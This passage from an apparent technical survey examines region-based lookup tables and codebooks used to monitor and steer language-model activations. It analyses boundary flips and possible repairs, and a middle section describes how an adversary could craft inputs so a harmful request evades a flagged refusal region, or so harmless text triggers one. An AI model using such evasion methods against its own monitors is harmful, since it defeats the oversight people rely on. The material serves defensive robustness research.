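These results may not apply to small codebooks. Vander Woude and colleagues note that a partition with fewer than d + 1 cells can't have d + 1 of them meeting, which rules out a table of 800 codes in the full 4,096 dimensions. If the activations occupy only 20 dimensions, 800 codes are more than enough for 21 regions to meet, but some regions may stretch across the whole cloud, and then the covering theorem doesn't apply. The theorems become relevant as the builder adds codes and the regions shrink. Even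 then, they prove only that crowded points exist, and real activations might never go near them.

The total surface area of the region boundaries matters more for an average activation. In d dimensions, a cube of volume 1 has a surface area of 2d. *Spherical Cubes and Rounding in High Dimensions* (Kindler, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2009) proved that another shape of the same volume also fills space without gaps and has a surface area of at most 4π√d. In 4,096 dimensions, that limit is about 804, compared with 8,192 for the cube. In 20 dimensions, it is about 56, compared with 40 for the cube, and the result doesn't guarantee any improvement over the cube below about 40 dimensions.

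They also studied random rounding, where a program draws the cells at random and then assigns each point to one. If the program rounds each coordinate separately, the probability that two points a distance δ apart in d dimensions land in different cells can be as high as about δ√d. Their method reduces this to about δ, but only if δ is much smaller than 2^(−d). In 20 dimensions, 2^(−d) is about a millionth of a cell's width.

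Any method that keeps every point within a fixed distance of its code has some points where a change of size δ flips the code with probability at least a constant times δ. If two points are so far apart that they must be in different regions, a straight path between them crosses at least one boundary, wherever the boundaries are. If the path is divided into 1,000 equal steps, the chances of a flip at each step add up to at least 1, so at least one step has a chance of 0.001 or more. Changing the shapes of the regions can make flips rarer but can't eliminate them.

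### Where the model's own behaviour changes

A flip would be reasonable if the model's behaviour also changed at that point. Language models do seem to have regions of their own. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations A and B that two prompts produced after the first layer. They replaced A with points along the straight line from A to B, ran the remaining layers each time, and measured how far the final layer's output moved.

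Researchers gradually moved a model's activation from its value for the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" to its value for the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". The output barely changed at first, jumped partway along, and then barely changed again. They interpret this as two stable regions with an edge between them. When they did the same with prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily, which they take as a sign that both activations are in one region.

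In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and untrained models had none. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. However, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) later reported flat areas of this kind in Gemma-2-9B and five other models.

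The stable regions are much larger than the regions of an on-off table, which would use the sign of every gate (a unit in the network that acts somewhat like a switch) as its key. Along a path that typically crossed one edge of a stable region, hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign in the last layer alone. The table would change rows at each sign change, mostly where the model's behaviour hardly changed.

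A codebook with a few hundred rows probably has the opposite problem. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, passed circles of activations through several layers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured where the layers pushed neighbouring points apart or drew them together. Activations from two randomly chosen texts were usually in separate "basins", where the layers draw points together, with a barrier between them where the layers push points apart. Artificial activations with the same average and spread generally shared a basin. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.94 or higher. If most unrelated activations have separate basins, each row of an 800-row table must cover a great many basins.

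Some barriers match labels a builder might want. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for refusing and another for complying. They asked the model why the sky is blue and moved the activation at the first token of its reply into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations at the tokens that followed were also in the refusal basin.

They also found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek, and used them to test whether the edges matter. They steered a model from English to Chinese using either the best fixed strength or a strength chosen for each activation to move it to the middle of the Chinese basin. On text from outside Wikipedia, the fixed strength produced a Chinese token 74.8% of the time and the adjusted strength 77.9%. The improvement is small but statistically significant, so the basins have at least some effect on what the model writes.

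The English basin was much larger than the other two. A codebook would put the boundary halfway between the average English activation and the average Chinese one, so it would probably classify some English activations as Chinese.

Straight-line distance can also mislead because models are more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations at an early layer toward various directions and recorded the angle at which the output changed substantially. By one measure, the most sensitive directions had up to 70 times as much effect as the least sensitive. The output also changed at smaller angles along directions for a single concept, such as wealth or gender, than along mixtures of two. According to their fitted curves, an activation has to rotate only about 5% further toward an even mixture of two equally sensitive concepts than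 toward either one alone. A codebook treats all of these directions alike, so two activations with the same margin could be at very different distances from a change in behaviour.

None of the three papers compares its regions with those of a codebook. A builder could make this comparison by repeating Janiak and colleagues' experiment on pairs of activations from neighbouring rows, and noting where the row changes and where the output jumps. A row may need splitting if the output jumps within it, and two neighbouring rows may not need different edits if the output stays flat where one row changes to the other.

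For small networks, a builder can prove that every input in a region gets the same answer. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, looked for such regions, each defined by a pattern of on and off neurons, and checked them with a program that proves facts about neural networks. One network they tested helps drones avoid collisions by advising turns such as "weak left". In one type of encounter, their best detailed pattern covered 26.36% of the situations in which the advice was "weak left". Dropping neurons that the proof didn't need from the pattern raised this to 32.43%. The other two-thirds of those situations were not in a proven region, and the proofs are still impractical for large image networks, let alone language models.

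### Building small changes into the table

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, put an on-off monitor on a network that steered a vehicle around a laboratory track. The monitor raised alarms when nothing unusual was happening, and Cheng suspected minor variations such as changes in the light during the day. Each variation could push a few neurons across their thresholds and produce a pattern that wasn't in the table.

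Cheng stores every pattern that a small change to a training image might produce. The builder chooses a layer and a size Δ. For each training image, the program calculates the range of values each monitored neuron could have if every value at that layer could be up to Δ higher or lower. If the whole range is above the neuron's threshold, the program stores a 1, and if the whole range is at or below the threshold, it stores a 0. Otherwise it stores "don't care", which matches either.

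For example, suppose a neuron computes twice one value minus another, and a training image gives 1.0 and 1.8. The result is 0.2, so with a threshold of 0 an ordinary monitor would store a 1. If each value can change by up to Δ = 0.1, the result could be between −0.1 and 0.5. Because that range crosses the threshold, Cheng's monitor stores "don't care". A pattern with ten such entries matches 1,024 ordinary patterns, but the storage method doesn't have to list them separately. A Hamming allowance would let any neurons differ, up to a set number, whereas this method lets a neuron differ only if a small change might flip it.

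On the track, the best ordinary monitor gave false alarms on 0.62% of images, and the new version lowered this to 0.125%. At ten images a second, that is one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Cheng reports that the new version still detected darkness, construction sites and ice about as often as before, but the evaluation was preliminary and gives no detection rates. Some other monitors had no false alarms at all but hardly ever gave a warning, so a low false-alarm rate by itself is poor evidence that a monitor works.

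The method provably gives no warning for an image if every value at the chosen layer is within Δ of the corresponding value for some training image. This guarantee covers only false alarms. The monitor may still miss an unfamiliar image because it matches a stored pattern, particularly since the calculated ranges are cautious and can include patterns that no small change would cause. Two new images that resemble each other but not the training data may also get different results, with only one matching a stored pattern, because the method moves the edges outward instead of removing them.

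This is also harder to adapt to a table of edits than to a monitor, which only has to check whether a pattern is familiar. Patterns with "don't care" entries from two different rows could overlap, and an activation in the overlap would match both rows.

In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe two simpler ways to make box monitors more tolerant. One widens every neuron's allowed range by a small buffer. The other warns only if more than a set number of neurons are out of range. Neither requires analyzing the network, but both may let through more of the unfamiliar inputs that the monitor is supposed to catch.

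### Other repairs and their costs

A program can refuse to use a row when the margin is below some δ. When it does return a row, no change shorter than δ could lead to a different row. But some activations get no answer. If activations were spread evenly in 20-dimensional cubes, setting δ to 1% of the width would leave a third of them without one. Abstaining also creates a new boundary where the margin equals δ, and a small change there can still turn an answer into no answer. That is usually less serious than a flip from "making a poison" to "household chemicals", especially if the program sends unanswered cases to a slower check.

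The loss is smaller if the program abstains only when the neighbouring rows differ in their edits. In the four-code example, neither A (cookery) nor C (polite refusal) has an edit, so a flip between them changes the record but not the model's behaviour.

Soft assignment instead blends the edits of nearby rows. Suppose the program weights each row by exp(−d²/4), where d is the distance to the row's code, and scales the weights so they add up to 1. The first prompt, at (4.5, 2.8), gets 57% of B's edit and 38% of D's. The reworded prompt, at (4.5, 3.1), gets 43% and 52%. After the edits, the two activations are about 0.6 apart, compared with 3.3 under hard assignment.

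However, the blended edit may not have the intended effect of either row's edit. The reworded prompt no longer reaches the refusal region and ends up at about (2.9, 2.7), just inside the cookery region and near the middle of the square, where all four regions meet. The builder tested D's edit at full strength, and half of it isn't enough to produce a refusal. The record also becomes harder to read, because each edit now comes from several rows.

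Using several overlapping tables can reduce label flips caused by arbitrary edges. The builder draws the regions differently in each table, for example by starting the clustering from different points, and takes the majority label. If a small change flips the label in each of five tables with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance that three or more flip together is about 0.1%. But the builder has to label five sets of regions, and the flips won't be independent when the text itself is ambiguous, because an activation halfway between two clumps will be near an edge in every table.

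A fifth approach, from *Consistent High Dimensional Rounding with Side Information* (Dunkelman, Geyzel and colleagues, 2020), stores a few extra bits with the first reading so that a second reading of the same thing rounds to the same result, provided the two are close enough. With single numbers, the program rounds the first reading to the nearest whole number and records whether the result is odd or even. It then rounds the second reading to the nearest whole number of the same kind. If the first reading is 0.49999, it rounds to 0, which is even. A second reading of 0.50001 would normally round to 1, but the nearest even number is 0, so the two agree. This works whenever the readings differ by less than 0.5.

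In d dimensions, the program gives each cell one of several colours so that cells of the same colour never touch. It then stores the colour of the cell containing the first reading. Dunkelman and colleagues proved that d + 1 colours are enough and that fewer won't always work. Twenty dimensions need 21 colours, which fit in 5 bits, and a million dimensions need 20 bits. But with the minimum number of colours, the largest difference the method can tolerate shrinks as d grows.

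Logging the colour along with each row could help with audits, because an investigator who reruns a prompt on different hardware can then recover the original row despite small numerical differences. It can't help with a new prompt, because there is no earlier reading to compare against.

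## Inputs chosen to land on the wrong side of a boundary

An adversary who wants the table to fail can search for inputs that cause a boundary flip, even where ordinary use would rarely cause one.

### What the adversary wants, controls and knows

An adversary might want to keep a harmful request out of a flagged region. In the four-code example, a request that belongs with D (making a poison) avoids D's edit if its activation lands in A's region (cookery). An adversary might also want to trigger an edit on a harmless input. A phrase in a shared document could push the activation into D's region, so that the model refuses an ordinary question about the document. Enlarging D's region makes its edit harder to avoid but easier to trigger on harmless inputs.

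An adversary can change the activation only through the model's input, by editing the text, or the pixels if the model reads images. Studies on images usually limit how much each pixel may change, so that a person won't notice. Text has no such natural limit, because even a one-word change is visible.

An adversary with the model's weights and the table's codes can compute every margin and test attempts in private. For a hash table, the random hyperplanes, or the seed that generates them, reveal as much as the codes. An adversary who sees only outputs has to send each input to the live system, which can log or limit attempts. But the edits change what the model writes, so its answers may reveal which row the program used.

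Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that a defence should at least withstand an adversary who knows the model's design and training method and can send it queries. They also reject defences that only slow the attacker's search, since a system that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

### Why rare failures don't stay rare

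Suppose a random rewording has a 1-in-1,000 chance of moving a text into another region. A user who sends ten messages has about a 1% chance of causing such a move. An adversary who tries 1,000 rewordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and 5,000 attempts raise this to 99%.

A guided search can be much faster. Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024) proved this in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* for a program that uses hash tables to find stored bit strings close to a query. Each table reads a random selection of the bits, and the program returns a stored string if it matches the query in at least one table and is close enough. The adversary knows the stored strings but not which bits the tables read, and looks for a miss, which is a query that is close to a stored string but gets no result.

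If the program misses any fixed query with probability δ, random guessing takes about 1/δ queries to find a miss. Kapralov and colleagues' adversary needs a number of queries that grows only with log(1/δ). It learns from each answer, because if changing a bit turns a match into a miss, the matching tables must use that bit.

Adding hash tables is therefore a poor defence. Doubling their number squares the chance of a miss, for example from one in a thousand to one in a million. Random guessing then takes 1,000 times as many queries, but the guided search takes only about twice as many. Many sets of tables also miss far more often than in this example. The five SimHash tables described earlier fail to match 8% of pairs of activations 10 degrees apart, so a dozen random attempts would typically be enough to find a miss.

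The proof requires a stored string with no others nearby. In real data, including handwritten digits and records of website visits, such a string may not exist, and the adversary could usually force a miss reliably only at distances well beyond those at which the program is guaranteed to return an answer. However, a table's examples of rare kinds of text tend to be isolated. The proof also assumes the adversary can submit any string of bits, which a person typing prompts can't do, and it doesn't cover random hyperplanes.

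### Can any text reach the other side?

An activation just across a boundary is a danger only if some input produces it. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, under realistic assumptions about how a model gets its weights, almost surely no prompt can reproduce the activation that steering creates.

A model has finitely many possible prompts of a given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 prompts of 20 tokens, but they produce only separate points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points has zero probability of landing exactly on another, whether the vector is random or a difference of means. If someone chooses a vector to match another prompt's activation, the two sequences almost surely separate again at the next token.

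They also searched for matching prompts in three widely used models and found none, and the closest candidates didn't reproduce the steered behaviour. The researchers warn against treating a successful edit to a model's activations as evidence that a user could get the same result with a prompt. The same warning applies to lookup tables. An experiment that edits activations to push them across a boundary measures the table's geometry, but it doesn't show whether a user's prompt could push them across.

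But a region covers many activations. An activation can be unreachable under the theorem even if it is a billionth of a unit from one that a prompt produces, and the table would treat the two alike. Any region with recorded examples is reachable, because real text produced those examples. An adversary's difficulty is reaching the region with text that still does what they want. For example, a request for poison would have to land in the cookery region and still get the model to answer it as a request for poison.

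### Looking up neighbours in hidden layers

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) describes the best-known attempt to use lookups on activations as a defence, and tests it on image classifiers. The method stores every layer's activations for all the training images. For a new image, it uses LSH to find the 75 training images with the most similar activations at each layer, and collects their labels.

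To judge a possible answer such as "7", the program counts the neighbours, across all layers, that have a different label. The score for "7" is the share of 750 other images whose correct labels have at least as many disagreeing neighbours. The program chooses the answer with the highest score and reports that score as its "credibility". An image whose neighbours are 4s in the early layers and 9s in the late layers should therefore get low credibility.

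On ordinary images, the method was about as accurate as the network alone. It also resisted some attacks that weren't designed to defeat the lookup. One attack on handwritten digits reduced the network's accuracy to 0.7%, while the lookup's accuracy was still 94.4%. Under another attack, the lookup's accuracy was only 16.8%.

Papernot and McDaniel then tried an attack designed for their method. It altered an image so that its first-layer activation resembled that of an image from another class. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of the range from black to white, the attack succeeded on 19.6% of digits. With a limit of 0.1, it succeeded on 70% of photographs of house numbers. They were somewhat reassured that the successful images often looked ambiguous to people or had turned into the wrong digit.

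Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, showed that the digit result had depended on a weak attack. A neighbour either gets a vote or doesn't, so a small change to the image usually leaves the count the same, and the adversary can't tell whether the change helped. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced this hard cut-off with a smooth curve during the search and targeted the votes at every layer instead of imitating one image at the first layer.

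| Attack on handwritten digits | Pixel limit | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.83% |
| Imitating the first layer | 0.2 | 88.91% |
| Targeting votes at all layers | 0.2 | 17.44% |
| Targeting votes at all layers | 0.3 | 0% |

Rejecting every answer with a credibility below 0.1 would let through 28% of the successful attacks at a limit of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3. It would also lower accuracy on ordinary digits to 91.15%, which is poor for such an easy task. Sitawarin and Wagner hadn't even designed their attack to raise credibility.

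Both tests assumed an adversary who knew the network and the training images. But under the same conditions, a lookup table with hard assignment would probably be easier to fool than Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, because it uses only one region at one layer. To fool Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, the adversary has to find an input with dozens of neighbours from the wrong class across several layers.

### Does discretizing absorb an attack?

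A change that stays within a region doesn't affect a table's output, so regions might filter out small adversarial changes. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) applies this reasoning to radio signals, proposing a codebook that keeps the important features and leaves out the adversary's changes.

An earlier defence, thermometer encoding, applied a similar idea to pixels. With ten levels, it turns a brightness of 0.66 into 1111110000, the same code as every other value between 0.6 and 0.7. Its inventors reported that a classifier for small colour photographs kept 50% accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.031, or about 8 brightness levels out of 256. Adding adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked images, raised this to 80%.

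Athalye and colleagues found that most of this robustness came from missing gradients. An adversary who knows a network normally uses gradients to find the pixel changes that do the most harm. The encoding's steps block gradients, as a codebook's nearest-code step does, so this search fails, but the harmful inputs still exist. To find them, Athalye and colleagues kept the steps when computing the network's answer but replaced them with a smooth ramp when computing gradients. This is a version of the straight-through estimator that builders use to train codebooks, so they could use the same method to attack a codebook.

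Accuracy fell from 50% to 0%. With adversarial training, it fell from 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The network had been trained against a weak attack and wasn't robust to a stronger one.

In the original results, images prepared against a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full knowledge of the defended network left it at 80%. Extra knowledge can't make the best possible attack weaker, so the full-knowledge attack must have been failing because it lacked gradients. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences and found that seven depended on missing or misleading gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

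Discretizing does seem to help with changes that weren't designed to cause harm. In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) gave an image classifier a code for each small patch of the image, drawn from a codebook of 1,024 entries. They trained it on ordinary photographs and tested it on sketches, paintings and damaged images.

| Test images | Pixels only | Codes only | Codes and pixels |
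|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 78.7% | 78.7% | 79.5% |
| Sketches | 28.6% | 39.1% | 34.6% |
| Photographs restyled as paintings | 10.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Unusually difficult photographs | 16.9% | 14.8% | 17.2% |

Codes discard fine texture, which pushes the classifier to rely on shape. When an image had the shape of one object and the texture of another, the share of the classifier's decisions that followed shape rose from 0.42 to 0.62 when it used both codes and pixels. Continuous features from a network with the same design as the one that produces the codes gave no such benefit, so discretizing probably mattered. However, the codes often lost small objects and text.

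These gains are compatible with the failure of thermometer encoding. The differences between a sketch and a photograph are unrelated to the codebook's boundaries, while an adversary looks for changes that the system still responds to. A lookup table might therefore make behaviour steadier on unfamiliar styles of text, but there is little reason to expect it to protect against a deliberate search for inputs that cross a boundary.

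### Attacks on codebooks in 2026

Two studies from 2026 attack codebooks directly. Both use image tokenizers, in which an encoder turns an image into a set of vectors and replaces each vector with its nearest code.

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, attacked UniTok, a tokenizer that can also classify images. Changing each pixel by up to two brightness levels out of 255 reduced its average accuracy on three datasets from 84.1% to 0.0%. They also tried a simpler attack that moved the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their original positions, without using the image's label or the codebook. In most tests on three classifiers, the simpler attack did nearly as much damage as one that used the labels, though it did worse when the permitted changes were very small.

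They then retrained the encoder so that its vectors moved less under attack. One version kept 65.1% accuracy at the two-level limit and 50.1% at four levels, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 77.8%. A milder version scored 82.4% on unaltered images and 60.3% at two levels. The codes and the boundaries between them did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the encoder. This suggests that steadier activations may help a language-model table more than better-placed boundaries would, though steadying them would mean retraining the model or adding an encoder in front of the codes.

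In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays and photographs of retinas and skin to push their vectors across region boundaries. They changed each pixel by no more than about one brightness level out of 255. One attack pushed each vector toward its nearest boundary, with no reward for going further once the code changed. The other kept pushing after the code changed. A linear probe then predicted a diagnosis from the resulting codes.

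| Tokenizer | AUROC, no attack | Attack stops at the boundary | Attack continues past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedITok | 0.919 | 0.868 | 0.239 |
| UniTok | 0.907 | 0.886 | 0.721 |
| LlamaGen VQ-16 | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.836 |

Both attacks changed at least 96% of the codes, so the number of changed codes doesn't explain the damage. The second attack moved the vectors about twice as far, and Loughzali and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from how far the vectors move past the boundary. MedITok's AUROC of 0.239 means the probe mostly ranked sick patients below healthy ones.

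The same difference appeared in LLaVA-Med, a medical language model that uses MedITok to read images. When the attacks could change pixels by at most about four brightness levels, 98% of the model's answers survived the attack that stopped at the boundary and 1% survived the one that continued. In one case, the model reported advanced diabetic disease in a healthy retina. Random noise of the same size changed 75% of the codes but did no harm. The test used a small set of images, but the gap is too large for the sample size to explain.

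Flips can still do harm in a lookup table, because neighbouring rows can have opposite edits. They change little for the probe and the language model because both receive the codes as vectors, and neighbouring codes presumably have similar vectors. The result suggests that giving neighbouring rows similar edits, wherever the labels allow it, would limit the damage.

No published study appears to attack a language-model codebook, such as TRACE's, at its boundaries. A useful test would search for rewordings that keep a text's meaning but change its row, and would search equally thoroughly for rewordings that fool a probe trained on the same examples. It should also use several kinds of search, since a table can look robust merely because one kind has nothing to guide it. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) uses several kinds of attack on speech recognition.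 They ignore the codebook, treat it as if it changed nothing, or replace the nearest code with a soft assignment that approaches the hard one as the temperature falls to zero.

### Continuous probes under the same pressure

Systems with and without a codebook both fail against an adversary with full knowledge unless they have been trained to resist the attack. When Loughzali and colleagues attacked their ordinary image classifiers, with no codebook involved, the AUROC fell to 0.00 at every size of change they tried. Athalye and colleagues found that a network with thermometer encoding and no adversarial training did no better than an ordinary one.

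A linear probe has one boundary, and the shortest way across it is always along the probe's weights, so an adversary who learns that direction can reuse it on every input. A table has many boundaries facing different ways, so a change that works for one text may not work for another. But the adversary can choose the nearest boundary, and a table with many flagged regions scattered through the space has more places where a harmless text could be wrongly flagged.

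Leaving a flagged region also doesn't help the adversary if the next region has a similar edit. If the builder surrounds "making a poison" with other rows that lead to refusal, the adversary has to cross several regions, whereas they would have to cross a probe's threshold only once.

A hard assignment gives no gradient, but this is little protection if the adversary has the codes. As with Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, they can use the smooth quantities behind the assignment, in this case the distances to the codes. If the adversary sees only outputs, a probe that outputs its score is easier to attack than a lookup table, because the score shows whether each attempt was an improvement. The table shows only whether the row changed, although Kapralov and colleagues' adversary succeeded with answers of that kind.

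Scores are more useful to the defender when they stay private. Someone searching for a probe's threshold will tend to leave a series of borderline scores in the log. With a lookup table, the same search will look like ordinary entries if the log records only region numbers and not each input's margin, meaning its distance from the boundary.

### Secret seeds, margins and random assignment

Keeping the hash seed or the codes secret prevents the adversary from testing attempts in private, but not from learning through queries, which is the case Kapralov and colleagues analyze. Secrecy may also be weaker than it seems if the model is public, since the adversary could build their own codebook from similar text. Its boundaries would be in somewhat different places, as happened with Rumbelow's rebuilt dictionaries, so an input that barely crossed one would often fail on the real table. An input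 deep inside a harmless region would be more likely to work on both.

A builder can replace the seed regularly so that an adversary's old queries are no longer useful. Each new seed creates new regions, so the table has to be refilled, but a program can do this automatically if the builder has kept the labelled activations. The adversary can still attack between replacements.

Kapralov and colleagues discuss stronger repairs, each with a drawback. One design never misses a nearby string, but an adversary might be able to make its searches very slow. Another is safe against adaptive queries but needs storage that grows with the number of bits, about 300 times as much for 300-bit strings. A third uses differential privacy, which adds noise to the answers so they reveal little about the design's random choices. In experiments with limited storage, the second and third designs held up well against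 this adversary.

Choosing a table at random for every lookup prevents an adversary from knowing which boundaries will apply, but it also gives them a new chance with each attempt. If a harmful text avoids the flagged region in 30% of the tables, it gets through 30% of the time, and an adversary who sends it ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success. A majority vote over all the tables would block the text every time, since 70% of them flag it. Random choice is more useful against someone trying to trigger an edit on another person's harmless document, since the attacker may get only one attempt.

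Randomness has a poor record as a defence in image classifiers. Athalye and colleagues tested a defence that resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its inventors had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0.0% by searching for changes that worked on average over many random draws, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) add in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that defences based on noise often appear robust because they obscure gradients, and that a defence can pass all five of the checks commonly used to detect this problem and still have it.

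Loughzali and colleagues tried a form of random assignment made for codebooks. It adds noise to each vector and finds the nearest code, repeats this many times, and picks the code that comes up most often. This was the only one of their six defences with a mathematical guarantee, but none repaired every kind of failure, and several stopped working against attacks designed to counter them.

Adding noise repeatedly and taking a vote should help little near a single flat boundary. The noise is equally likely to push an activation either way, so with enough repetitions the vote goes to the side the activation was already on. The boundary doesn't move and the margin doesn't widen. Voting could make a difference near corners where several regions meet.

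A margin guarantees that a small enough change to the activation won't move it across a boundary. To extend this guarantee to the input, a builder would need to know how far a change to the input can move the activation. If each of 20 layers can at most double a change, the only certain limit on the final change is about a million times the original, so even a large margin in activation space may guarantee almost nothing about changes to pixels. For text, it isn't clear how to start this calculation, because replacing a word isn't a small change.

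Refusing to act on activations with small margins is still useful, since it forces an adversary to push the activation further past the boundary. It stops attacks that barely cross, like the first of Loughzali and colleagues' two kinds. The second kind continues well past the boundary, so it would give the table an activation with a large margin in the wrong region.

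## Steering by region: choosing the edit and when to apply it

The harm from a boundary flip depends on what the program does after it finds the region. It can replace the activation with the region's code, so later layers compute from the code alone. It can apply one stored edit in certain regions and leave all other activations unchanged. Or it can store a different edit for each region and apply the one that matches. Researchers have tried all three on language models, and the boundaries cause different problems in each.

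### How far the output jumps at an edge

Suppose the program adds the vector v_a in region a and the vector v_b in the neighbouring region b. If activation x is in region a and activation y is just across the edge in region b, they differ by (x − y) + (v_a − v_b) after the edits. As x and y get closer together, the first term shrinks to zero but the second stays the same, so the edited activation jumps by ‖v_a − v_b‖ at the edge.

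If region b has no edit, v_b is zero and the jump is the full length of v_a. If the program replaces activations with codes, the jump is the distance between the two codes, and all the activations within a region come out identical. In the four-code example, D's edit is (−3, 0), B's is (0, −1), and A and C have none, so the jumps are:

| Edge between | Replace with the code | Switch only D's edit on or off | Apply each region's edit |
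|---|---|---|---|
| A (cookery) and B (household chemicals) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A (cookery) and C (polite refusal) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B (household chemicals) and D (making a poison) | 4 | 3 | 3.16 |
| C (polite refusal) and D (making a poison) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Giving neighbouring regions similar edits shrinks these jumps. If the edits are unrelated, the jumps will be large, because unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. When both edits have length 1, the jump between them has length about 1.4, which is larger than either edit.

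Soft assignment makes the edit change gradually across a region boundary instead of jumping. It weights each edit in proportion to exp(−d²/s), where d is the activation's distance to that edit's code and s sets the width of the blend. If codes a and b are a distance L apart, an activation that is a distance t past the boundary, on b's side, gives b's edit a weight of 1/(1 + exp(−2Lt/s)). This weight rises from 10% to 90% over a distance of about 2.2s/L.

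With L = 4 and s = 4, that distance is 2.2, so more than half the gap between the codes gets a real mixture of the two edits. Reducing s to 0.4 shrinks the mixed zone to 0.22, but the blend then acts almost like a hard table, because a step of 0.1 across the edge changes the edit by 46% of the full difference, up from 5% at s = 4.

### Replacing activations with codes

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) inserts codebooks into language models and retrains the models with the codebooks in place. Each codebook takes the output of an attention head or an MLP block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) and replaces it with the sum of the k codes that have the highest cosine similarity to it. The residual stream stays continuous because the codebooks discretize only what each head or block adds to it.

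The models learned to predict the next token through this bottleneck. In early experiments, Tamkin and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the codes, but the results were much worse. Replacing a finished model's activations with codes therefore probably requires retraining the model.

They first tested the method on an artificial language with 100 hidden states. Each state is a two-digit number with ten randomly chosen permitted successors. A small four-layer model receives only a string of digits and has to continue it with permitted successors. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

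| Where the codebooks are | Codes summed by each | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 96.77% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.39% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 63.65% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 76.32% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 91.53% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 95.82% |

Applying codebooks to only the attention heads barely reduced the model's accuracy. Once the codebooks also covered the MLP blocks, the model needed 128 codes at a time to get close to its original accuracy. But nobody could read a table of summed codes row by row, because choosing even 4 codes from 2,000 allows about 660 billion combinations.

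Tamkin and colleagues studied the 63.65% model because each of its codebooks passes on a single code. Some codes in its MLP blocks responded to one particular state with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons at the same recall. The researchers then replaced the current state's codes with those of another state at 500 random transitions. The model's predictions moved almost entirely to the new state's successors. Swapping codes in only one MLP block, or in all the attention heads, had much less effect because the model stores the state in several blocks. A lookup table that edits a single layer could fail for the same reason.

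The bottleneck made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, had a loss of 2.41 without codebooks. With codebooks on the attention heads, the loss was 2.74 with 8 codes per head and 2.55 with 64. A loss of 2.41 corresponds to choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens, and 2.74 to choosing among about 15. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters had a loss of 2.72, so using 8 codes per head removed roughly all the benefit of the larger model. The codebooks apply to every token, including the great majority that need no steering.

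### Switching a stored correction on or off

GRACE leaves most activations alone. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, designed it to correct a deployed model's mistakes one by one without changing its weights. Each entry in its table has three parts:

- The key is the activation that entered a chosen layer when the model made the mistake.
- The value is a vector that replaces the layer's output. The program finds it by gradient descent, adjusting the vector until the model gives the right answer.
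- The radius says how close a new activation has to be to the key.

At run time, GRACE follows the ball rule. If an activation falls within the nearest key's radius, that key's value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer runs as usual.

The radii change as corrections accumulate. If a new mistake is far from every key, the program adds an entry with a standard starting radius. If it is close to an existing key with the same correct answer, the program expands that key's radius to include it. If it is close to a key with a different answer, the program adds a new key and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

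Suppose activations are single numbers, the starting radius is 1, and the first mistake adds a key at 0. A second mistake at 1.6 has the same correct answer, so the first key's radius grows to 2. A third mistake at 1.0 has a different correct answer, so the program adds a key there and cuts both radii to 0.5. The activation at 1.6 is now outside both balls, so the model repeats its mistake there.

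In the original experiments such losses were rare. Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 corrections to a question-answering model with 60 million parameters, using only 137 keys. At the end, the model scored 0.96 on the corrected questions, and its score on its original test had fallen from 0.72 to 0.69. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same mistakes scored 0.82 on the corrected questions and 0.56 on the original test.

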